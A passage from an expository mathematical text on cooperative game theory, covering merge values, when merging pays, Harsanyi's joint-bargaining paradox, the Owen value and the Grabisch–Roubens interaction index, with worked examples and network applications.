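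Kępczyński and Skibski prove that, given some standard conditions, a group value that satisfies both the dummy coalition axiom and the null player axiom must come from merging the group into one player. Under the dummy coalition axiom, the weight of the dividend $m(T)$ can depend on the size of the group and the number of outsiders in $T$, but not on how many members of the group are in $T$. Under the null player axiom, the weight can't depend on the size of the group either, because we could add any number of null players to the group without changing its value. The weight can therefore depend only on the number of outsiders, just as it does when the group is one player. If single players must also get their Shapley values, the merge value is the only possibility.

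### Who is the best addition to a group?

Suppose that we have chosen a group $S$ and want to add one more player, $i$. The contribution of $i$ to a coalition $T$ of the remaining players may depend on whether $S$ is there too. The increase in the merge value combines the two cases:

$$M_{S \cup i}(v) - M_S(v) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus (S \cup i)} \Big( a_t \big[v(T \cup S \cup i) - v(T \cup S)\big] + b_t \big[v(T \cup i) - v(T)\big] \Big),$$

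$$a_t = \frac{t!\,(n-s-t)!}{(n-s+1)!}, \qquad b_t = \frac{(t+1)!\,(n-s-t-1)!}{(n-s+1)!}.$$

In a monotone game neither bracket is ever negative, so adding a player never lowers the merge value.

The weights $a_t$ and $b_t$ add up to $t!\,(n-s-t-1)!/(n-s)!$, which is the Shapley weight for player $i$ in the game without $S$. Flores and colleagues use this to split the increase into two parts:

$$M_{S \cup i}(v) - M_S(v) = \phi_i(N \setminus S, v) + \psi_{[S]\,i}(v_{[S]}).$$

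The term $\phi_i(N \setminus S, v)$ is what $i$ would be worth if the group weren't there at all. The other term measures how much $i$ and the group help each other. For any two players $i$ and $j$ in an $n$-player game, Flores and colleagues define their average complementarity as

$$\psi_{ij}(v) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus ij} \frac{t!\,(n-t-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup ij) - v(T \cup i) - v(T \cup j) + v(T)\big].$$

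The bracket is the amount by which $j$'s presence raises $i$'s contribution to $T$. It is positive if $i$ and $j$ complement each other when added to $T$ and negative if they duplicate each other's work.

In game C, adding player 2 to the group $\{1\}$ raises the merge value from 1/3 to 1, an increase of 2/3. Without player 1, players 2 and 3 need each other for a majority, so player 2 is worth 1/2. The bracket is 1 when player 3 is absent, with weight 1/3, and −1 when player 3 is present, with weight 1/6. The average complementarity is therefore $1/3 - 1/6 = 1/6$, and $1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3$ matches the increase.

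These weights add up to 1/2 for any number of players. The weight of $T$ is the probability that exactly the members of $T$ arrive before $i$, with $j$ arriving later, and $j$ arrives after $i in half of all orders. Flores and colleagues say that $\psi$ can be read as an interaction index in the sense of Grabisch and Roubens, but it is neither the index those two axiomatized nor half of it. With three players, the Grabisch–Roubens index gives each case weight 1/2, so for players 1 and 2 in game C it is 0, while $\psi$ is 1/6.

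In the double-star network, the formula shows why one center has a better partner in the hub than in the other center. With the first center removed, the hub is worth less than the second center (1/56 compared with 1/8), but its complementarity with the first center is higher (19/72 compared with −1/90).

Complementarity doesn't always determine which player is the best addition to a group. Flores and colleagues also analyzed the network of the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001, in a game where a connected coalition is worth the total of its members' assigned weights. Al-Omari had the highest Shapley value. Al-Shehri ranked third with 5.56 and Al-Shehhi fifth with 2.20, but Al-Shehhi was the better addition to Al-Omari, with an estimated gain of 1.21 against 1.14. Al-Shehri's links to the rest of the network ran through Al-Omari, so without Al-Omari his value fell to 1. Al-Shehhi's rose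 to 2.59, so he added more despite a complementarity of −1.38 with Al-Omari.

### The case against merging

Kępczyński and Skibski object that merging alters the game and ignores how the members interact. Suppose that players 1 and 2 together produce one unit and do not interact with other players. Each might make half a unit alone, neither might be able to make anything without the other, or either might make the whole unit alone, with the second adding nothing. The merge value of the pair is 1 in all three cases. This follows from the dummy coalition axiom, which discards every coalition that contains only part of the group.

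But someone who controls the whole group, like the firm that gives out free samples, doesn't need the discarded information. Flores and colleagues give another example, in which police turn several members of a criminal network into double agents. If the police are sure to turn all of them, only coalitions that contain all or none of the group matter. If one might refuse, coalitions that contain only part of the group also matter, so the merge value is no longer the right measure.

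Kępczyński and Skibski also object to the tie in game A, since removing $\{1,3\}$ does more damage than removing $\{1,2\}$. The tie appears because the merge value averages over possible numbers of outsiders, and the cases where $\{1,3\}$ adds 0 offset those where it adds 2. Merging alone doesn't cause the tie, because the external value also treats the group as one player but ranks $\{1,3\}$ higher. A decision maker who knows that everyone else will be present has no reason to include the case with no outsiders in the average. The merge value makes more sense for someone who controls the group but doesn't know who else will take part.

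### An advice network, and estimation by sampling

Flores and colleagues applied the merge value to 32 people in a consulting company, using data on who sought advice from whom. They wanted to find small groups that could lead the formation of working teams. A coalition's worth was the number of different teams of four or five people that could be formed within a single connected part of it. They call the merge value in such a network-restricted game the Myerson group value.

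*Assessment of groups in a network organization* (Flores, Molina Ferragut and Tejada Cazorla, 2016) presents the Myerson group value as a way to assess how well a group can achieve an organization's goals. In a network with three clusters, persons 12 and 7 had the highest individual values, but as a pair they ranked only sixth. They are on either side of the connection between two clusters, so they partly duplicate each other. The best pair was 12 and 18, who both belong to the middle cluster and together connect it to the other two. The best groups of three and four, however, were the three and four people with the highest individual values.

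Exact calculation is rarely practical with 32 people. For one pair, the formula sums over $2^{30}$ coalitions of outsiders, about a billion, and each of the 496 pairs has its own merged game. Flores and colleagues instead used a sampling method that Castro, Gómez and Tejada published in 2009. It puts the fused player and the outsiders in many random orders and averages the value the group adds to the players ahead of it.

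They did the same for the 15-person network from the previous section, with 7,000 draws per group. They estimated 2.52 for the pair $\{5,11\}$ (95 percent confidence interval 2.46 to 2.58) and 2.39 for $\{5,4\}$ (2.33 to 2.45), and the intervals do not quite overlap. Among groups of three, $\{5,4,11\}$ and $\{5,2,11\}$ both lead to 10 expected adopters if nobody else takes up the product unprompted. The groups' merge values are 3.55 and 3.37, so $\{5,4,11\}$ is the better choice if other people may adopt the product on their own.

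## Whether merging pays, and how the proceeds are divided

In game C, three-player majority, players 1 and 2 have Shapley values that add up to 2/3, but as a single player they are worth 1. If the Shapley value sets everyone's pay, they earn 1/3 more by merging. We call this difference the gain from merging:

$$G_S(v) = M_S(v) - \sum_{i \in S} \phi_i(v).$$

The outsiders together lose whatever the group gains by merging, because the Shapley values add up to $v(N)$ both before and after the merger. In game C, player 3's value drops from 1/3 to 0.

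To get the gain in terms of dividends, take a coalition $T$ that contains $q \geq 1$ members of $S$ and $t-q$ outsiders. The merge value includes a fraction $1/(t-q+1)$ of $m(T)$, and the sum value includes $q/t$. The difference is

$$\frac{1}{t-q+1} - \frac{q}{t} = \frac{t - q(t-q+1)}{t(t-q+1)} = -\frac{(q-1)(t-q)}{t(t-q+1)},$$

and therefore

$$G_S(v) = -\sum_{T \cap S \neq \varnothing} m(T)\, \frac{(q-1)(t-q)}{t(t-q+1)}.$$

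The fraction is zero when $T$ contains only one member of $S$ or no outsiders. For any other coalition the fraction is positive, so the group loses by merging if the coalition's dividend is positive and gains if the dividend is negative.

The gain from merging a pair therefore depends only on the dividends of larger coalitions that contain both players, not on the pair's own dividend. Each such dividend has weight $-(t-2)/(t(t-1))$, where $t$ is the size of the coalition. The weight is −1/6 for coalitions of three or four players and −3/20 for coalitions of five.

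### The joint-bargaining paradox

In the unanimity game $u_N$, each of the $n$ players gets $1/n$. If two of them merge, there are $n-1$ players, all still necessary, so the pair's share changes from $2/n$ to $1/(n-1)$, which is a loss whenever $n \geq 3$. In game B the pair falls from 2/3 to 1/2, and in a large game it loses almost half its value. Bigger groups can lose more. If nine players out of ten merge, their combined share falls from 9/10 to 1/2.

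John Harsanyi pointed this out in 1977, and it is known as the joint-bargaining paradox. It is odd because the merger doesn't change what anyone can achieve. Even before the merger, no group could achieve anything without both players.

Voting by majority gives the opposite result. Suppose that $n$ people have one vote each and a bill needs $r$ votes. Everyone's Shapley value is $1/n$. A merged pair casts two votes together, so it is decisive if $r-2$ or $r-1$ others have arrived before it. Unless $r$ is 1 or $n$, these are two of the pair's $n-1$ equally likely positions, so merging raises the pair's combined value from $2/n$ to $2/(n-1)$. With 100 voters and 99 votes needed, the value rises from 0.0200 to 0.0202. If the bill needs all 100 votes, merging lowers it to 0.0101.

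Haller (1994) studied this kind of merger in *Collusion Properties of Values* as a proxy agreement, in which one player acts for both. He found that the agreement never weakens the two players in a non-trivial majority game where every player has one vote, but can weaken them when votes have different weights.

### What the paradox counts against

The Shapley value shares this problem with every rule that divides all of $v(N)$ and treats interchangeable players alike. Any such rule must give each player $1/n$ in $u_N$, and must give the pair $1/(n-1)$ after the merger. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005) prove in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games* that no such rule makes merging neutral in every game, even if we consider only monotone convex games. (A game is convex if a player's contribution never falls as the coalition she joins grows.) Game B is monotone and convex, so it is enough to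 prove this.

If a linear rule never penalizes two players for merging, it never rewards them either, even if the rule isn't efficient. By linearity, every payoff in the game $-v$ has the opposite sign to the payoff in $v$, so a gain from merging in $v$ would be a loss in $-v$. This argument is in Casajus (2010), *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*. It needs all games to be allowed, because $-v$ may not be superadditive when $v$ is. If we only allow superadditive games, the rule that gives each player $v(i)$ is linear and never penalizes a merger.

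We could instead blame the fact that a merged group counts as one player. Suchan Chae and Paul Heidhues proposed that players who merge give up several "rights to talk" and keep only one. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, modeled this with a bargaining procedure. A randomly chosen member of each bloc proposes a division of the proceeds, which the other members must accept. One bloc's proposal then goes to everyone else. If anyone rejects it, the whole proposing bloc drops out with some probability. When each bloc is equally likely to have its proposal chosen, merging can lower the members' payoff, as in Harsanyi's example. When a bloc's chance is proportional to its size, the members keep their rights to talk, and the pair in game B keeps its 2/3.

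Under this second procedure, a bloc of $s$ players facing separate outsiders gets a share $s/(s+k)$ of a dividend that involves $k$ outsiders, so its value is the chaining value from the previous section. In the published version of the paper, Vidal-Puga (2012) reports that the paradox disappears for convex games. But a bloc can now raise its value by taking in a null player, who adds only another chance to make a proposal. Vidal-Puga accepts this and argues that null players may have bargaining power too. That is plausible if everyone takes part in the negotiation, but much less so if we want to know what a group contributes.

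So the paradox seems to me to count against using the Shapley value or merging without deciding what a player is, rather than against either of them. As we saw with unanimous votes, $1/(n-1)$ is a sensible measure of the pair's power. But if the number is their pay and they are free to negotiate separately, they should negotiate separately. The possible loss from merging is also limited in a superadditive game, where Flores and colleagues show that the merge value is never below $v(S)$, the amount the members can secure without outsiders.

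### When outsiders make merging profitable

Jean Derks and Stef Tijs showed in 2000 that a group does not lose by merging if every coalition with a positive dividend either lies inside the group or shares at most one player with it. Flores and colleagues restate this result, which follows from the gain formula because only coalitions with zero or negative dividends remain in the sum. The condition holds for every group exactly when no coalition of three or more players has a positive dividend. Game C satisfies this, since its only dividend for a coalition of that size is −2. Game B does not, and no group ever gains by merging in a positive game.

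The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is hard to interpret if we don't think in dividends. For pairs, there is a more intuitive result. Let $\Delta_{ij} v(T)$ be the bracket in the previous section's formula for average complementarity, that is, the amount by which $j$'s presence raises $i$'s contribution to a coalition $T$ of outsiders. Let every player turn up independently with probability $x$, and let $g(x)$ be the average of $\Delta_{ij} v(T)$ over the outsiders who turn up. If $i$ would contribute $a_i(x)$ on average without $j$ there, her average contribution is $a_i(x) + x\,g(x)$, because $j$ is there with probability $x$. The same goes for $j$. Together, as one player, they contribute $a_i(x) + a_j(x) + g(x)$. Merging therefore adds $(1-2x)\,g(x)$, and the Shapley value averages this over all $x$:

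$$G_{ij}(v) = \int_0^1 (1-2x)\, g(x)\, dx.$$

The factor $1-2x$ is positive when few outsiders are present and negative when many are. The pair therefore gains from merging if $g$ falls as more outsiders join and loses if $g$ rises. If $g$ is constant, the positive and negative parts cancel. This is Segal's (2003) result in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining* that merging is profitable when other players reduce the pair's complementarity and unprofitable when they increase it.

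In game B, players 1 and 2 are useful to each other only when player 3 is present, so $g(x) = x$ and the integral is −1/6. In game C, $\Delta_{12} v$ is 1 without player 3 and −1 with player 3, so $g(x) = 1-2x$ and the gain is 1/3.

Complementarity alone does not determine whether merging pays. Knudsen and Østerdal show this with two convex games, in which no two players are ever substitutes. In the four-player game, coalitions of one, two, three and four players are worth 1, 3, 6 and 9, and merging raises a pair's combined payoff from 9/2 to 14/3. In the three-player game, one player is worth 1, two are worth 2 and three are worth some amount $a > 3$, and merging lowers a pair's combined payoff from $2a/3$ to $(a+1)/2$. A pair's complementarity drops from 1 to 0 once both outsiders are present in the four-player game, but rises from 0 to $a-3$ when the outsider joins in the three-player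 game.

Segal also splits a merger into two contracts, which helps to explain where the money comes from. In the version from 2000, an exclusive contract makes player $j$ wait until $i$ arrives, and an inclusive contract brings $j$ forward to $i$'s arrival if she would otherwise come later. A merger does both. For players 1 and 2, the only orders that matter are those in which player 3 arrives between them:

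| Order of arrival | Contract that applies | Change for the pair in game B | Change for the pair in game C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 1 | exclusive (2 waits for 1) | 1 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | inclusive (2 comes early) | 1 to 0 | 0 to 1 |

Each order has probability 1/6. In game C, player 3 completes the majority in both orders, and each contract prevents this. In game B, the inclusive contract causes the entire loss, because player 2 gives up the chance to arrive last and collect the whole unit.

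A pair's worth on its own can still affect the gain, because it enters the dividends of larger coalitions. Vidal-Puga discusses a three-person economy, due to Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis, with $v(1) = v(2) = 1$, $v(3) = 43/16$, $v(13) = v(23) = 31/8$ and $v(N) = 83/16$. If everyone has the same information, players 1 and 2 can make 5/2 together, and merging raises their total by 1/16. If their information differs, they can't trust each other enough to make more than 2 without player 3, and merging lowers their total by 1/48. Player 3's presence lowers the pair's complementarity from 1/2 to 1/8 in the first case and raises it from 0 to 1/8 in the second.

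Merging can also produce gains for some pairs and losses for others in the same network. Flores and colleagues estimated merge values for the group behind the Bali bombing, using a game where a connected coalition is worth more if it has many relationships relative to how much contact they involve. Samudra had a Shapley value of 0.358, Muklas 0.048 and Feri 0.032. Samudra and Muklas together were worth 0.453, a gain of 0.047, but Samudra and Feri were worth only 0.350, a loss of 0.040. Flores and colleagues attribute Feri's low merge value with Samudra to redundancy, since Samudra had all of Feri's direct contacts. Redundancy does not by itself explain the loss, because the two Shapley values already reflect some of it.

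### A firm and its workers

Segal applied his result to games with an indispensable player, such as a firm without which the workers can produce nothing. The firm and any worker are always complements, but as Flores and colleagues explain, the two gain by merging if the worker is a substitute for the other workers and lose if she complements them. Two workers who are substitutes gain by merging if the other workers make them closer substitutes.

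Suppose a firm $p$ can produce one unit with either or both of two workers. The firm has a Shapley value of 2/3 and each worker has 1/6. The dividends are $m(p1) = m(p2) = 1$ and $m(p12) = -1$, so any pair gains 1/6 by merging. If the workers form a union, they become indispensable too, and their total rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If the firm instead merges with worker 1, their total rises from 5/6 to 1 and worker 2 gets nothing. If the firm needs both workers, this is game B, and any pair that merges loses 1/6.

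*The value of being indispensable* (Stancsics, 2022) studies one central player, such as an employer, who faces a very large number of small players, such as workers. If output is proportional to the number of small players raised to the power $\alpha$, the central player gets $1/(1+\alpha)$ of the total and the small players share the remaining $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$. If all the small players merge, only two players remain, and each gets half because both are indispensable. When $\alpha = 1/2$, each extra worker adds less than the one before, and a union raises the workers' share from 1/3 to 1/2. When $\alpha = 2$, each extra worker adds more, and a union lowers their share from 2/3 to 1/2.

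### Why the Banzhaf value is neutral for two players but not for three

The Banzhaf value fixes $x$ at 1/2 instead of averaging over all $x$. The factor $1-2x$ is then zero, so merging two players doesn't change their total in any game. This property, called 2-efficiency, goes back to Lehrer's *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988).

The Banzhaf value is the only semivalue with this neutrality. In $u_{12}$ a semivalue gives each player the mean of $x$, and the merged player gets 1, so neutrality requires a mean of 1/2. In $u_{123}$ each player gets the mean of $x^2$, and a merged pair gets the mean of $x$, which is 1/2, so the mean of $x^2$ must be 1/4. The variance of $x$ is then $1/4 - (1/2)^2 = 0$, so $x$ is always 1/2.

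We can also characterize the Banzhaf value with far weaker assumptions. In *On an Axiomatization of the Banzhaf Value without the Additivity Axiom*, Nowak (1997) replaced additivity with the requirement that a player's value depend only on her marginal contributions. He kept 2-efficiency, symmetry and the dummy player axiom. Casajus later proved that 2-efficiency and the dummy player axiom are enough.

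Haller found that the Banzhaf value is also immune to what he calls an association agreement, in which whichever player arrives first brings the other along. The two agreements can change a pair's total Shapley value in opposite directions. With 100 voters and 67 votes needed, the pair's total is 0.0200 without an agreement, 0.0202 with a proxy agreement and about 0.0135 with an association agreement. The association agreement lowers the total because the first of the two players tends to arrive early.

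Neutrality for pairs does not extend to larger groups, even though we can merge any group two players at a time, because the first merger can change the value of a player who has yet to join. In game B, each player has a Banzhaf value of 1/4. Merging players 1 and 2 gives them 1/2, as neutrality requires, but player 3's value also rises from 1/4 to 1/2, since she now needs only one other player to be present. When she joins, the total is $1/2 + 1/2 = 1$, whereas the three original values add up to 3/4. In game C, merging players 1 and 2 makes player 3 null, so the total for all three falls from 3/2 to 1. The Shapley value, by contrast, is neutral when all the players merge, by efficiency, but generally not when two of them do.

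### Dividing a bloc's proceeds

The merge value gives the group's total but does not specify how the members share it. In 1977, Guillermo Owen proposed a way to divide such a total in games where the players are split into blocs that bargain as units. *The Axiomatic Approach to Three Values in Games with Coalition Structure* (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008) explains that the Owen value applies the Shapley value twice. Each bloc first gets its Shapley value in a game where the blocs are the players. The members of each bloc then play a second game among themselves, in which a subset is worth what it would get in the first game if the rest of its bloc were gone. Each member gets her Shapley value in this second game.

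If the firm needs only one of two workers and forms a bloc with worker 1, the bloc gets 1. In the inner game that divides this amount, the firm alone is worth 1/2, because without worker 1 it would bargain with worker 2 and they would get 1/2 each. Worker 1 alone is worth 0, because worker 1 would get nothing without the firm. The firm and worker 1 split the remaining 1/2 equally, so the firm gets 3/4 and worker 1 gets 1/4.

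Before the merger they had 2/3 and 1/6, so each of them is better off by 1/12, exactly half of the gain. This is no accident. Roger Myerson showed that, under the Shapley value, player $i$ loses as much when $j$ leaves the game as $j$ loses when $i$ leaves. The difference between what the two could get without each other is therefore the same as the difference between their Shapley values. If they form the only bloc, the Owen value gives each of them

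$$\phi_i(v) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, G_{ij}(v).$$

If merging raises two players' combined payoff, each of them therefore gains, and neither has to be compensated for agreeing to merge. In game B, merging lowers the payoff of each of the two from 1/3 to 1/4. Larger blocs don't always share the gain equally, since a null player in the bloc gets nothing.

A bloc's total is its merge value only if the outsiders remain separate. In the four-player unanimity game, players 1 and 2 start with 1/2 between them and drop to 1/3 if they alone form a bloc. If players 3 and 4 then form a bloc too, each pair gets 1/2 again. Vidal-Puga considers the Owen value a good measure when the blocs are given in advance, as in wage bargaining between firms and unions or tariff negotiations between countries. The members then do not have to decide whether they would do better apart.

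## The Grabisch–Roubens interaction index: what it measures and how to compute it

Two players gain by merging if outsiders make them less complementary, so the gain is a poor measure of how complementary they are to begin with. In game A, which has two separate pairs, players 1 and 2 gain nothing by merging, although neither can produce anything without the other. The Grabisch–Roubens interaction index measures this dependence for groups of any size. Like the merge value, it is an average over coalitions of outsiders.

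### Joint differences

For two players, the obvious measure of interaction is $v(ij) - v(i) - v(j)$, the pair's dividend. It is positive if they produce more together than separately, and negative if they partly duplicate each other's work. Marichal, in *An axiomatic approach of the discrete Choquet integral*, regards it as only a rough measure. It covers only the case in which no other player is present. In game B, the three-player unanimity game, the dividend of players 1 and 2 is 0, but when player 3 is present, neither of them can achieve anything without the other. In game C, three-player majority, their dividend is 1, but when player 3 is present, either of them is enough.

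We therefore have to repeat the comparison for every coalition $T$ of outsiders. This gives the joint difference from the formula for average complementarity, which we can also write as

$$\Delta_{ij} v(T) = \big[v(T \cup ij) - v(T \cup i)\big] - \big[v(T \cup j) - v(T)\big].$$

Exchanging $i$ and $j$ leaves the result unchanged.

For larger groups, we take differences repeatedly. Start with the marginal contribution $\Delta_i v(T) = v(T \cup i) - v(T)$ and add one member at a time:

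$$\Delta_{S} v(T) = \Delta_{S \setminus i} v(T \cup i) - \Delta_{S \setminus i} v(T), \qquad i \in S,\quad T \subseteq N \setminus S.$$

With three players, $\Delta_{ijk} v(T)$ is the amount by which $k$'s presence changes the joint difference of $i$ and $j$. It is also the amount by which $i$'s presence changes the joint difference of $j$ and $k$, and $j$'s presence that of $i$ and $k$. As Fujimoto and colleagues point out, if one of the three has no effect on how the other two interact, then none of them does.

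Writing out all the differences gives an alternating sum over the subsets of $S$, with $l$ for the size of $L$:

$$\Delta_S v(T) = \sum_{L \subseteq S} (-1)^{s-l}\, v(T \cup L).$$

When $T$ is empty, this is the dividend $m(S)$. In general, it is the sum of the dividends of all coalitions that consist of $S$ and any members of $T$.

In game C, the joint difference of players 1 and 2 is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$ without player 3 and $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$ with player 3. The joint difference of all three players is therefore $-1 - 1 = -2$, which is the dividend of the triple.

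### Averaging over the outsiders

The index first averages the joint differences over all outside coalitions of the same size, and then averages over the $n-s+1$ possible sizes:

$$I_S(v) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus S} \frac{1}{n-s+1} \binom{n-s}{t}^{-1} \Delta_S v(T).$$

For a pair, this becomes

$$I_{ij}(v) = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus ij} \frac{1}{n-1} \binom{n-2}{t}^{-1} \Delta_{ij} v(T),$$

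and for a single player it is the Shapley value. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, interpret the index as the expected joint difference when the group joins a random coalition of outsiders.

The index uses the same weights as the merge value. It also includes the coalitions that contain only part of the group, which the merge value leaves out, and the worth of each coalition in the game appears in the formula exactly once.

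In the example Kępczyński and Skibski used against merging, a pair that produces one unit together has a merge value of 1, whatever each player can produce alone. The interaction index is 0 if each can produce half a unit alone, 1 if neither can produce anything alone, and −1 if either can produce the whole unit alone.

The dividend form follows from the arrival story for the merged game. Suppose that a coalition $R$ contains all of $S$ and $r-s$ outsiders. The joint difference at $T$ includes $m(R)$ exactly when all those outsiders are in $T$. If the group arrives as one player, the chance that it comes after all of them is $1/(r-s+1)$. Adding up over the coalitions, and writing $T$ again for $R$, we get

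$$I_S(v) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} \frac{m(T)}{t-s+1}.$$

The merge value includes the dividend of every coalition that contains at least one member of $S$, while the index includes only the dividends of coalitions that contain all of $S$. A dividend included in both has the same weight in each. The two are therefore equal when $S$ is a partnership, because then every coalition with a nonzero dividend contains either all of $S$ or none of it.

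For game A, the formula gives 1 for $\{1,2\}$ and 0 for $\{1,3\}$, although the two coalitions have the same sum value and the same merge value. The higher index doesn't make $\{1,2\}$ the more valuable group, since removing $\{1,3\}$ reduces the total worth more. In game B, the index of $\{1,2\}$ is 1/2, because the only nonzero dividend belongs to a coalition of players 1, 2 and one outsider. In game D, where players 1 and 2 are substitutes, the index is −1.

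### The multilinear extension

The index is also an integral, which is convenient when we have a formula for the game instead of a list of worths. The formula uses a function that Guillermo Owen introduced in 1972. Let each player $i$ turn up independently with her own probability $x_i$. The expected worth of the coalition that forms is

$$F(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} v(T) \prod_{i \in T} x_i \prod_{i \notin T} (1 - x_i) = \sum_{\varnothing \neq T \subseteq N} m(T) \prod_{i \in T} x_i.$$

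This is the multilinear extension of the game. It extends $v$ because setting every probability to 0 or 1 gives the worth of a coalition, and it is multilinear because it is linear in each variable separately.

Since $F$ is linear in $x_i$, its derivative with respect to $x_i$ is the expected worth if $i$ is certain to come, minus the expected worth if she is certain to stay away. That is her expected marginal contribution. Differentiating again with respect to $x_j$ gives the expected joint difference of $i$ and $j$, and so on for each further member of the group. If we then give everyone the same probability $x$, which means staying on the diagonal of the cube of possible probabilities, we get

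$$\frac{\partial^s F}{\partial x_{i_1} \cdots \partial x_{i_s}}(x, \dots, x) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} m(T)\, x^{t-s}, \qquad S = \{i_1, \dots, i_s\}.$$

The integral of $x^{t-s}$ from 0 to 1 is $1/(t-s+1)$, so

$$I_S(v) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial^s F}{\partial x_{i_1} \cdots \partial x_{i_s}}(x, \dots, x)\, dx.$$

Other measures of interaction take the derivative at a single point. The derivative at $x = 0$ is the dividend $m(S)$, and at $x = 1$ it is the joint difference with all the outsiders present. At $x = 1/2$ it is the Banzhaf interaction index, which Roubens proposed. For a pair in the four-player unanimity game, the derivative is $x^2$, so the Banzhaf index is 1/4 and the Shapley index is 1/3.

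We can now compute the index of $\{1,2\}$ in game C in three ways:

- The joint differences are 1 and −1, each with weight 1/2, so the index is $1/2 - 1/2 = 0$.
- The dividends are $m(12) = 1$ and $m(123) = -2$, so the index is $1 - 2/2 = 0$.
- The multilinear extension is $x_1x_2 + x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_1x_2x_3$. Differentiating with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ leaves $1 - 2x_3$, and the integral of $1 - 2x$ from 0 to 1 is 0.

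For a pair, the derivative along the diagonal is the function $g(x)$ from the analysis of mergers. The index, the average complementarity $\psi$ of Flores and colleagues and the gain from merging are all integrals of this function with different weights:

| Measure | Weight on $g(x)$ | $\{1,2\}$ in A | $\{1,3\}$ in A | $\{1,2\}$ in B | $\{1,2\}$ in C | $\{1,2\}$ in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
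| Interaction index | $1$ | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | −1 |
| Average complementarity | $1-x$ | 1/2 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | −1/2 |
| Gain from merging | $1-2x$ | 0 | 0 | −1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |

Average complementarity gives more weight to cases with few outsiders. The gain from merging is always twice the average complementarity minus the index.

### What a zero means

The zero in game C does not mean that players 1 and 2 are independent, only that their two joint differences cancel.

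This also happens with more than three players. Suppose $n$ people have one vote each and a bill needs $r$ votes. If $r-2$ others support it, the bill needs both $i$ and $j$, and their joint difference is 1. If $r-1$ others support it, either vote is enough, and the joint difference is −1. With any other number of supporters, the joint difference is 0. The index gives each possible number of other supporters the same total weight, so the 1 and −1 cancel and the index is zero for every pair unless $r$ is 1 or $n$.

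The same thing happens to larger groups. With 100 voters and 51 votes needed, the index is zero for every group of 2 to 50 voters. This seems to me a weakness if we want one number for a group, since these voters do affect one another.

The information isn't lost, though, if we have the index for all groups. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens show how to recover the dividends:

$$m(S) = \sum_{T \supseteq S} B_{t-s}\, I_T(v),$$

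where $B_0, B_1, B_2, \dots$ are the Bernoulli numbers $1, -1/2, 1/6, 0, -1/30$ and so on. In game C, the index is 0 for $\{1,2\}$ and −2 for all three players, so the pair's dividend is $0 - \tfrac{1}{2}(-2) = 1$, as it should be. It follows that two players never affect each other's contributions exactly when the index is zero for every group that contains both of them.

For a group of three or more, another reason not to read a zero as independence is that smaller parts of the group may still interact. In game A, player 1 can do nothing without player 2, but the index of $\{1,2,3\}$ is 0 because player 3 has no effect on how the other two interact. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore interpret a zero to mean only that, on average, there is no simultaneous interaction among all the members.

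### What the sign means

A positive index for a pair means the two players are complements on average, and a negative index means they are substitutes on average. If the game is monotone and $v(N) = 1$, the index of a pair lies between −1 and 1, because each joint difference is one marginal contribution minus another.

For three players, the sign shows whether the third player's presence raises or lowers the joint difference of the other two, on average. It need not match whether the three are complements or substitutes. Suppose any one of three lamps is enough to light a room. Each pair has the index $-1 + 1/2 = -1/2$, as we would expect of substitutes, but the index of all three is +1. If lamp 3 is off, lamps 1 and 2 duplicate each other, and their joint difference is −1. If lamp 3 is on, neither of them adds anything, and their joint difference is 0. Lamp 3 therefore raises the joint difference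 by 1. With four such lamps, the index of all four would be −1.

The signs can also differ in a convex game, where every pair has a non-negative index. In the four-player game from the discussion of mergers, coalitions of one, two, three and four players are worth 1, 3, 6 and 9. Each pair has an index of 2/3, but each group of three has an index of −1/2, because two players stop being complementary once both of the others are present. Fujimoto and colleagues use a condition called $k$-monotonicity to guarantee a non-negative index for every group of two to $k$ members. It requires all the joint differences of those groups to be non-negative, which is the same as convexity for $k = 2$ and stronger for larger $k$.

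In practice, people often stop at pairs. Grabisch and Labreuche (2004), in *Fuzzy measures and integrals in MCDA*, say that interaction among more than two criteria is fairly difficult to understand, and that pairs are generally enough for modeling decisions. A model limited to pairs also needs far fewer parameters. A normalized game with 10 players has 1,022 free worths, but 54 numbers determine it if every coalition of three or more players has a dividend of zero. The voting example shows what a model limited to pairs can miss.

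### From Owen to Grabisch and Roubens

Owen defined the index for pairs in 1972, in the same work as the multilinear extension, and applied it to superadditive games. The index then went largely unnoticed. In *Application of the Choquet Integral in Multicriteria Decision Making*, Grabisch and Roubens still wrote that, to their knowledge, game theory had no notion of interaction.

Toshiaki Murofushi and S. Soneda rediscovered the pair index in 1993 while studying how to rate objects on several criteria. Decision theorists sometimes give a weight to every group of criteria, not just to each criterion. These weights form a monotone game with $v(N) = 1$, called a fuzzy measure or capacity, in which the criteria are the players. The number of weights doubles with each new criterion, so they soon become hard to interpret. Murofushi had proposed in 1992 using the Shapley value to measure each criterion's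 importance, and the interaction index was meant to show how two criteria work together. He and Soneda derived it from multiattribute utility theory, which studies preferences over objects with several features.

Grabisch extended the index to groups of any size in 1997. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, then gave axioms for it and for its Banzhaf counterpart, and brought the subject back to cooperative games. Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2018), in *An interaction index for multichoice games*, later defined an index for games in which each player can participate at several levels instead of only taking part or staying out.

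### An example with school grades

Grabisch, in *The application of fuzzy integrals in Multicriteria Decision Making*, explains the pair index with a school that grades students in mathematics, physics and literature. The school leans towards science, so it gives the subjects weights in the ratio 3:3:2. It also wants to favor students without weak points. With marks out of 20, the weighted mean fails to do this:

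| Student | Mathematics | Physics | Literature | Weighted mean | Choquet integral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong in science | 18 | 16 | 10 | 15.25 | 13.9 |
| Strong in literature | 10 | 12 | 18 | 12.75 | 13.6 |
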